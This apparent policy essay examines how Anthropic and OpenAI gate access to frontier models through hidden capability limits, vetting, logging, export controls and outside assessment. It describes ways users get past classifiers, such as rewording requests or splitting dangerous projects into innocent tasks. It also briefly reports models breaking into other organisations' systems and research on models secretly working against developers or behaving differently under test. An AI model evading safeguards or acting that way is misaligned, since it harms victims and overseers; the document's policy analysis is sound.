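Users at least knew when Fable's security or biology classifiers triggered. But Anthropic launched the model on 9 June with another restriction. If someone asked for help building the most advanced AI models, Fable would give a deliberately worse answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had disclosed this restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card.

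The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train very large models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic said it could alter the user's request before the model read it, adjust the model's internal calculations as it answered (with "steering vectors"), or make a small change to the model's weights. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

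Anthropic's reason was that it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore a written rule.

AI researchers objected mainly to the policy's secrecy and to Anthropic restricting its competitors. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

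Anthropic ended the secrecy within 48 hours and apologised. According to its revised system card (Anthropic, 2026), Claude's apps now send these requests to an Opus model and notify the user. Through the API, the developer receives a refusal with a reason and can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

A reasonable argument for hiding the restriction was that users who see a block can rephrase the request until it gets through, but may conclude that the model is bad at the task if they get a poor answer instead. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, ClaudeDevs warned on Anthropic's behalf that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so the company would have to block more harmless requests while it improved the classifiers.

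The argument against hiding a block is stronger, because most of the people a broad block stops are likely to be honest. They can appeal, apply for approval or use another model if they see the block, but otherwise they may spend days building on a bad answer. They also can't report a mistake they don't know about, and the company needs those reports to correct its classifiers.

The second objection still applied after the reversal. *Behold Mythos!* compares the remaining restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build rival software. Anthropic may be sincere about safety, but the restriction also protects its business, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

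### How much misuse do the blocks prevent?

Nobody has measured how much misuse these gates prevent. In its September system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a set of harmful security exchanges. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise the kinds of request in the set, but the test didn't measure how many real users send such requests or what they do after being blocked.

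The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how much harmful use a gate slows, even though the developer already has it. Many of those requests are harmless, as the biology questions were. One person can also produce dozens of blocks by rewording the same request, and a program that retries automatically can produce thousands. A malicious user who is blocked may also carry on with another company's model.

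The count of blocked requests also misses people the gate deters and people who evade it. Someone who gives up after reading that he must show his ID never sends a request, so the count leaves out the gate's clearest success. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a person can divide a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. If none of them triggers a classifier, the misuse succeeds without adding to the count.

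Account bans are slightly better evidence, because a company usually has more than one request to judge by. The case in the Tom's Guide headline shows that Anthropic acts on such suspicions. But a ban still depends on the company's judgement of the user's intent, and it covers only people the company noticed. A rise in bans after a gate opens could reflect more misuse or better monitoring.

A developer could learn more by comparing confirmed cases of misuse before and after it changes a gate. The August biology update would have been a good time to make that comparison. Fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests because the company had changed its classifier, while the number of people who wanted a biological weapon presumably stayed the same.

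## How does a gate make institutions accountable?

Suppose a tester at an approved security firm uses an AI model to break into a hospital that never hired the firm. To hold someone accountable, the AI company needs a named party, a duty that the party accepted, a record of what the party did, and a consequence for breaking the duty. The company would struggle to do this if the account belonged to an invented person or if nobody could show what the account's owner did. These conditions matter because vetting will sometimes fail. OpenAI admits in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

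Under a general release, users also accept rules and the company may keep records, but it may not know who the users are. An approved channel is much better at establishing who users are and what they are obliged to do, but its records and penalties are less dependable.

### The name and the duty

OpenAI, like Anthropic, checks that an applicant organisation exists. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-checking company Persona emails the contact named on the form and verifies the business. OpenAI then reviews whether the organisation is suitable.

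The verified name belongs to the account's owner, who may not be the person misusing the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic can still use the name to contact the right company, which can then find out whose login the thief used.

Anthropic's usage policy applies to every Claude user. It bans activities such as spreading malware, but allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Approved users accept narrower limits. Anthropic's September approval email relaxed safeguards only for the uses described in the application. Applicants therefore set some of their own limits, and a vague description gives Anthropic less to enforce.

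OpenAI's contract is more detailed. Its terms for organisations, as of August 2026, appear in English in the Telugu version of its application form. The organisation guarantees that its answers are true and must report any important change. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, and it is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. If it reasonably suspects misuse, it must tell OpenAI immediately.

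OpenAI also counts it as abuse when a user exceeds his permission. If the hospital had hired the firm to test its website and the tester then copied patient records, he would still have broken the rules.

### When the approved user is an organisation

An organisation may have thousands of employees, so its name alone does not identify the tester. Both AI companies encourage customers to limit access to particular people. Anthropic advises them to treat approval like any other privileged access, giving the highest tier to the few people whose work requires it and no access to employees who do no security work. OpenAI recommends leaving Daybreak off by default and turning it on for chosen roles. It also tells new customers to name the person who will run their first project and the person who will review it, which gives the organisation two people to ask if something goes wrong.

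Senior managers are not always involved. Anthropic requires a company officer's approval only when a firm wants to use Claude for its clients. The person who signs OpenAI's form must declare that they have the authority to do so and have obtained the necessary internal approvals. This declaration makes it harder for the firm to claim later that a junior employee joined without its knowledge.

Because the approval belongs to the organisation, all its employees could lose access if one of them misuses the model. Neither company has committed to punishing a whole firm for one person's conduct, but both have reserved the right to withdraw a firm's access. A firm that depends on the model therefore has a good reason to police its own staff. It is better placed to do this than an AI company because it knows which client a tester was supposed to be working for, can ask whether that client agreed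 to the test, and can dismiss the tester if not.

Approval also has some commercial value. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, a promotional announcement by a security company, describes the vetting as "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". The company evidently hopes that approval will impress customers, and it would lose that advantage if Anthropic removed it from the programme.

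The threat of losing access can also encourage a firm to hide misuse. If the security firm catches its tester misusing the model, it must report him to OpenAI, but it risks suspension by doing so. It is more likely to report him if it expects OpenAI to find out anyway, so the duty to report misuse works best when the AI company can see some of the evidence itself.

Applicants also make promises about their security, and some are easier to check than others. Anthropic's Console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. OpenAI requires organisations to enforce single sign-on, a company-wide login, wherever they use Daybreak Red, and by default it accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list. But no setting can confirm that a firm ran a background check on its tester. Somebody would have to ask for the documents, and OpenAI's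 terms allow it to request them as a condition of continued access.

A promise that nobody checks in advance can still be useful after an attack. Under OpenAI's terms, false information on the form is a serious breach of contract. OpenAI could therefore act against a firm for lying about its security without proving that the firm intended the attack. This will not deter a careless firm that expects never to have an incident, because nobody may ever discover its false answers.

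### Who keeps the record?

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers its Mythos models as well as Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each request might look like an isolated mistake, but the attack is recognizable when the requests are viewed together.

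By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. If an automatic system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. These controls give customers some protection against misuse of the conversations.

Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If the hospital discovers the break-in six weeks later and the systems flagged nothing, the most useful evidence may be gone. The rule is better suited to catching misuse in progress than to investigating an old attack.

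Some customers will not let an AI company keep their data even for 30 days. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its first verification programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic now admits such organisations if they have an exemption from its retention rule. It can withdraw the Fable exemption in response to misuse, according to its *Covered Models*.

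The two companies have been competing to offer something more permanent. In August, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect misuse without retaining business customers' data, while Anthropic still required retention (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. Anthropic later announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which had still not become generally available by early December. The arrangements differ in who could investigate the tester:

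| Arrangement | Who holds the requests and answers | Who learns about suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Mythos | Anthropic or, on some channels, the cloud company | Anthropic, whose reviewers can read flagged conversations |
| Anthropic with zero data retention | Only the customer, if it keeps its own logs | Filters can block a request, but Anthropic has no stored conversation to review |
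| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and fully automated review | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, whose own staff investigate |
| OpenAI with zero data retention and Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer gets a full alert; OpenAI learns only its category and severity |

Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Many of them accepted that a person should review alarms but wanted their own employees to do it, because strict rules govern who may see their data. Review by a bank's own employees should work well if a thief or a dishonest employee misuses the bank's account, since its security team will want to stop the misuse.

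It works much less well if the organisation itself is dishonest. A security firm that attacked the hospital deliberately would receive the warnings about its own attack. If Anthropic did not learn of them too, it might not know to remove the firm. The risk is small with a large, regulated bank, but the verification programme also admits small testing firms that Anthropic knows much less about.

OpenAI's system gives the company at least a limited warning. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company can use the alert's category and severity to decide whether to act, but its staff cannot read the conversation. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can choose to share the evidence. An honest customer would often do so, but might be unable to if the conversation contained a client's secrets. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to suspend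 the customer without knowing exactly what the customer had done.

When OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, outsiders could not confirm that it could trace patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI promised a technical paper for September. It now generally requires the system for API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

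### Harm that is hard to trace

Even a complete record may not connect a user to an attack. Suppose the tester asks for an exploit in March and uses it from his home computer in May. The hospital's investigators might recover the attack program, but it may not show whether an AI model wrote it, or which one. They would have to ask the AI companies to compare it with their stored answers, and they might not find a match if the tester had rewritten it.

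The request itself may also have been acceptable. Red Team Access exists so that approved firms can write exploits. If the tester never mentioned the hospital, the record shows an approved user doing approved work, and the evidence of wrongdoing is elsewhere.

Tracing harm is harder when another company stands between the AI developer and the user. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so that the approved party is the one that does the testing. According to Anthropic, a firm that uses Claude to serve clients must also name a security contact and confirm six security commitments.

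OpenAI has a partner programme that lets security companies build approved capabilities into their products or offer services in which their trained staff operate the model. Darktrace, a cybersecurity company, announced in June that it had joined (Digital IT News' *Darktrace Joins OpenAI Daybreak Cyber Partner Program*). When a partner offers a service, it can identify the employee who makes a request, but a request made through a product may start with a customer whom OpenAI has never vetted. OpenAI can hold the partner responsible, but it may need the partner's records to find the customer.

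A developer's contractors can also make it harder to assign blame. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* reported that configuration mistakes at Irregular, a contractor testing the models, might explain how the models got out. Irregular was not an approved customer, but the same problem could arise with one. Even a perfect record of a model's actions would not settle how to divide the blame between the company that built it and the company that set up its environment.

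### What happens to someone who breaks the rules?

Anthropic's published penalties are to narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI's terms go further. The company can suspend a customer without a refund, impose new conditions or take legal action. The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, meaning that it must cover what OpenAI has to pay to others because somebody used the approved credentials in breach of the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. If the hospital sued OpenAI over the tester's attack and won, the security firm would have to pay the damages and reasonable legal fees, however large. (Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.)

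The indemnity gives firms a strong incentive to guard their credentials, but its main purpose is to protect OpenAI, and it gives the hospital no right to compensation. If a court decided that OpenAI owed the hospital nothing, the firm would have no damages to reimburse, though the hospital might still sue the firm directly. A small firm might also be unable to pay. The strength of the incentive therefore depends partly on how courts treat AI developers and how much money the firm has.

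Exclusion also affects users unevenly. It could be disastrous for a testing firm that has built its business around the model, but it comes too late for someone who joined the programme to obtain one exploit and already has it. An excluded firm could also apply to the other company's programme, where the reviewers might not know why it had lost access.

There seems to be no widely reported case of Anthropic or OpenAI suspending an approved user for misuse. The companies may handle such cases privately, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that misuse is rare. But it means other approved users have no well-known example to deter them.

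The threat of losing access encourages good behaviour only if customers can expect to keep their access by behaving well. In the best-known case, customers lost access regardless of how they had behaved. On 12 June, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to limit foreign nationals' access to its newest models after the government discovered a way around their safeguards. Anthropic said it had to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone as a result, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026).

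### The comparison with banks

"Know your customer" rules require banks to check their customers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares these rules to Anthropic's programme. A bank learns what a customer normally does so that unusual activity stands out, and it examines riskier customers more closely. For Anthropic, the riskier customers are those who do offensive security work. Helton found it unclear whether the company was trying to make AI safer or to protect itself from liability for future attacks. OpenAI's indemnity clause suggests that OpenAI is at least partly motivated by legal protection, but the clause also gives customers a reason to be careful.

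Banking rules also provide government oversight that a contract lacks. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and regulators can fine banks that neglect their checks. OpenAI's terms instead require customers to report misuse to OpenAI. A law modelled on the banking rules could require AI companies to report serious misuse, keep records for longer and have someone audit their customers' security promises. This would fill several of the gaps described above, but it would also give more people access to sensitive information about companies' weaknesses, and the cost of audits would fall hardest on small security firms.

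The law could also make an AI company liable for carelessly approving a dangerous customer. The company would then have a financial reason to investigate applicants properly. But it could also protect itself by approving only large, well-insured companies, which would exclude many of the independent researchers who find software flaws. A narrower rule could hold the company liable only if it ignored its own procedures or clear warnings. The hospital would then have to prove what the company knew, and might need records that privacy arrangements keep from the company.

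### If the tester had downloaded the model

The developer of an open-weight model can impose a duty by attaching a licence that forbids attacks, but it can do little else to hold users accountable. For the reasons Shevlane gives, it would have had no record of the tester's requests and no way to withdraw access.

He could still go to prison, because laws against computer intrusion apply whichever model he used. Police might trace him through the server he attacked from, his payments or his messages, and his employer might have logs of what he did on its machines. The gate helps because an AI company may notice the misuse before the hospital does, and already has the name of a firm that agreed to take responsibility for it.

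Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company that runs them on its own servers. That company can verify customers, keep records and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. But customers who dislike those conditions can download the same model and run it themselves, which they cannot do with Mythos unless someone steals the weights.

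## Who should decide who gets in, and who checks them?

In April 2026, Anthropic alone chose who could use Mythos Preview. In June, the US government forced the next version offline and then decided which organisations could have it back. By December, Anthropic was again deciding most applications, but the government still had several ways to intervene.

### How the government became a gatekeeper

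At first, organisations that wanted Mythos had to persuade its developer, Anthropic. Axios reported that they spent two months lobbying for access. Anthropic had named its best-known partners but had not published a full list by April, when Tech Brew published *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary procedure for examining the most advanced models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* pointed out that the order left open how they would choose. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking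 Government Review of AI Models*, the order also stated that nothing in the section on this procedure authorised mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered customers abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

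The government was worried about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, replied that almost nobody in his industry saw any factual basis for the export controls.

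On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI did not name the customers, and said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default".

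For four days, a few organisations could use Mythos while nobody could use Fable, the version with stricter safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government knew who the Mythos users were, whereas anyone could have tried to get around Fable's safeguards. But it also meant that a novelist lost access to Fable because of a problem with its security filters.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may be right, but the government may also have lifted the restriction because it got the safeguards it wanted.

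In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies could use new models. One of its sources expected future releases to need explicit government approval for each partner. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House planned to do this through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. A White House official denied it, saying release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

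The two accounts may differ little in practice, because a company will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just taken a rival's product offline. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House hearing that month that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order, according to S&P Global (2026).

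The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that nobody outside the process knew which organisations would count as trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* later reported that companies were still confused about membership, which it described as possibly one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America.

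### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's June letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and that this one had no interagency review.

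The letter relied on two legal powers, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds problems with how Commerce used both. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows Commerce to require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that Commerce had some factual basis for its concern about those services. But the letter covered every foreign national, including, for example, a Canadian accountant, and the firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

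The harder legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If an engineer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Canadian colleague, the law may treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". But a Fable user sees only answers, not the model's weights or source code.

Commerce had taken the same view of other online software. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of a program in the cloud was not an export, provided the user received no underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked it.

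The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training an imitation of a model on enough of its answers. If a foreign laboratory can do this with Fable, giving the laboratory access might amount to giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Someone with a compiled program can sometimes reconstruct its source code, with great effort, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of imitating a model should be treated differently.

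On 23 June, an American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Lutnick withdrew the restriction a week later, but that did not settle whether he had the power to impose it.

### What is in force in December

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick said a licence is "no longer required" to export either model or to let foreigners in the United States use it. But the powers he cited remain in force, so Commerce could try to impose the same requirement on another model. A company that received such a letter might have to obey it for weeks before a court ruled.

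The June order remains the basis for early government testing and the choice of trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's voluntary procedures. The framework written under the order was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

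Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These promises concern how the companies control their models and do not let the government choose their customers.

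Developers again seem to be the ones deciding ordinary applications for access. Anthropic's published procedure involves the government only in Specialized Access, the tier for attacks on critical systems. CNBC's source therefore appears to have been wrong about how most people would get approved. The administration may have more influence over who tries a model before its release, but that part of the process is still secret.

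### Developer, government or third party?

Suppose a small Polish firm that tests hospital software applies to use Mythos. The model's developer knows the most about what the firm could do with it. The developer's staff trained the model, wrote the classifiers and can see how people try to defeat them. They can also change a safeguard within days, or cut off the firm if it starts attacking hospitals. But they may not know that one of the firm's owners has worked for Russian intelligence.

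The developer also has a financial interest in whom it approves. Axios notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI restrict dangerous capabilities while still making money from them. A company that needs revenue might approve the Polish firm too easily. It might also reject the firm for selling a competing service, since both developers now offer security products. Fear of being blamed for an attack makes the developer more cautious, but it could also lead it to favour large, famous customers over small ones with equally good reasons to apply.

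A government may know about the owner's past. It can also make its decision apply to every developer, whereas a firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI. Kessler said the US government makes its own assessments of the models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even Anthropic said after the June letter that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", though it said the letter did not meet this standard.

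But governments have interests of their own. Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, runs the secret tests that determine which models the framework covers. The Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. An agency that breaks into foreign computers through software flaws has a reason to keep foreign defenders from finding those flaws. This conflict of interest makes the NSA poorly suited to control access, though it doesn't prove that the agency has kept anyone out.

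Officials can also use access to reward or punish companies. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that a federal judge permanently blocked one of these designations in August because the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. An appeals court upheld the other in September. The export dispute was separate, but the same administration would be judging Anthropic's products and customers.

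Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to regulate advanced AI, objected in June that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, without a law or any oversight. She wants a civilian agency to make those decisions in public. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about speed, because a published rule might take months to write and models change quickly. But with a written rule, the Polish firm would at least know what it had to prove.

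Shevlane suggested that a neutral third party decide who gets access. It would have nothing to sell and no intelligence sources to protect. It could publish its criteria, apply them to every developer's customers and explain its refusals. But it would need experts who understand the models, and those experts would need information from the developers. It would also need warnings from intelligence agencies, which are unlikely to share them with a private body.

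Some outside expertise already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). But assessing models is different from vetting customers. Someone also has to pay for the work, and if developers pay the body that approves users, it may hesitate to refuse their best customers.

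It may be better to divide the job among several bodies. A public agency could write the criteria, the developer could run the checks, and intelligence agencies could warn about particular applicants. A separate panel could hear appeals, whereas at present a firm that Anthropic rejects can ask only Anthropic to reconsider. The main drawback of dividing the job is delay, which matters most to organisations already under attack.

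### Who gets left out?

Whoever decides which companies get access to a model can change which ones succeed. Security companies used to compete mainly on their staff, data and infrastructure, but Axios argues that access to models has become another advantage. If two firms test software for the same clients and only one has Mythos, the other may lose its clients for reasons unrelated to its skill. The effect could last after access is opened to everyone, because the favoured firm will have had months to build products and win contracts.

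*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small AI developers fear customers will prefer closed models because those look "government-approved". The August framework leaves out open-weight models, which saves their developers some trouble but prevents the models from earning that approval. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Large companies can hire lawyers to deal with such a regime, but small ones may not know the rules.

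David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, had a different objection. He warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting access to American models would undermine the country's plan to win the AI race. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model in July, he said the rest of the world would not follow American rules. American companies do lose some sales when access is restricted, but his objection is weaker against restrictions that apply only to security work and leave most other uses alone.

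Foreign defenders have more to lose. In July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allies while criticising Europe for not having a stronger AI industry. Allies also could not tell whether they might become trusted partners under the August framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

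The usual reply is that wider access creates more chances for theft and that hostile governments might work through friendly countries. These risks are a good reason to check foreign applicants carefully but a weaker reason to refuse them as a group, because a flaw in a Polish hospital's software may exist in American hospitals too. Some excluded countries will also turn to alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some purposes, especially when anyone can download and run them.

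Even a foreign government that is granted access may not be able to make full use of it. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, obtained access to Mythos but has used it only for small, controlled experiments, because it doesn't want to send large amounts of sensitive government data to servers it doesn't control. After what happened in June, it also has to consider that the US government could switch the model off.

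Even within the United States, small defenders have had trouble getting access. Many of them, such as a town's water company, also have nobody who could use the model well. Anthropic responded mainly by opening applications on 6 October. Two days later it announced its Cyber Mission, which includes free scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help defend power grids, water systems and transport. The company said Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, but conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

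Help of this kind suits small organisations better than an account they don't know how to use. It also requires less trust in recipients, because they never direct the model. But Anthropic still decides whom to help, and a town it turns down has few equally good alternatives.

In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have it. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect American power, water and other essential systems. If the purpose was to protect critical systems, CISA should have been near the top of the list of approved users. Its staff could have used the model's findings to decide which warnings to send first.

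Restricted access to Mythos was meant to give defenders a head start, but it reportedly left out one of the most important defenders initially. Anthropic may not deserve all the blame. Trump had ordered agencies in February to stop using its products, and although a judge temporarily blocked that order in March, the two sides were still in court. The White House was reportedly preparing a version of Mythos for several agencies. Public-sector security teams can now apply for Mythos through Amazon's government cloud, and some can use it on data covered by US arms export rules, according to unwire.hk.

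### Who inspects the gatekeeper?

Outsiders need access to a model to test whether its safeguards work. They usually have to get that access from the developer, which therefore helps choose its own inspectors. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

How much access evaluators need depends on what they want to check. With "black-box" access, they can only send requests and read the answers, which is enough to test whether a classifier blocks a request for an exploit. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, while "white-box" access includes the weights, training data and development records. Someone investigating whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test may need much more than its answers.

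More access also gives an evaluator more to lose or steal. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts and listed seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that lasts longer than needed. They recommend giving evaluators only the access a test requires, for a limited time. This is sensible, but a company could use the same principle to keep an evaluator away from embarrassing evidence. Someone other than the company should be able to judge whether a restriction is really about security.

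OpenAI's new assessor programme illustrates the problem. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, the company named four organisations for the first stage. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
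- METR will run two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check how its models behave after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

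Depending on the job, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is far more access than customers get, but critics replied that it is still far less than employees get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

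Those rules could discourage the people an inspector most needs to hear from. An engineer who believes her manager ignored a warning is unlikely to say so if OpenAI will learn about the conversation. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated how its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI fired him, he said the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

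OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR report. Starting with limited access is reasonable for a pilot, but OpenAI decides what counts as confidential, so readers will have to trust its judgement about what to remove.

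Checking the government is a different task. The June letter reached the public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, said of the August framework that "if only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work". Congress can demand some answers, as it did about the missing interagency review, but Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained about Fable beforehand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

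None of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking who gets into Daybreak, its access programme for security work. The accord's auditors will monitor the safety of models rather than admissions. An auditor of admissions would need a sample of accepted and rejected applications, with the reasons for each decision. It could check whether similar firms got the same answer, and whether the developer's competitors or foreign firms did worse than others. It could also submit applications from a few invented firms with false credentials and see how many the gatekeeper lets in.

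## How much harder does a gate make misuse for a determined person?

An impulsive user may give up when a website asks for a passport, but someone who has decided to extort money from a hospital will look for another way to do it. How much a gate hinders that person depends on what they would do instead.

### The cheapest route

He has four broad options. He can find a way past the gate and use the gated model. He can run a weaker open-weight model on his own computer. He can obtain a copy of the gated model, through theft or distillation. Or he can do without AI, using his own skills or hiring someone else's. If he is sensible, he chooses whichever costs him least in money, time and effort:

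effective cost = min(gated model, open model, copy, no AI)

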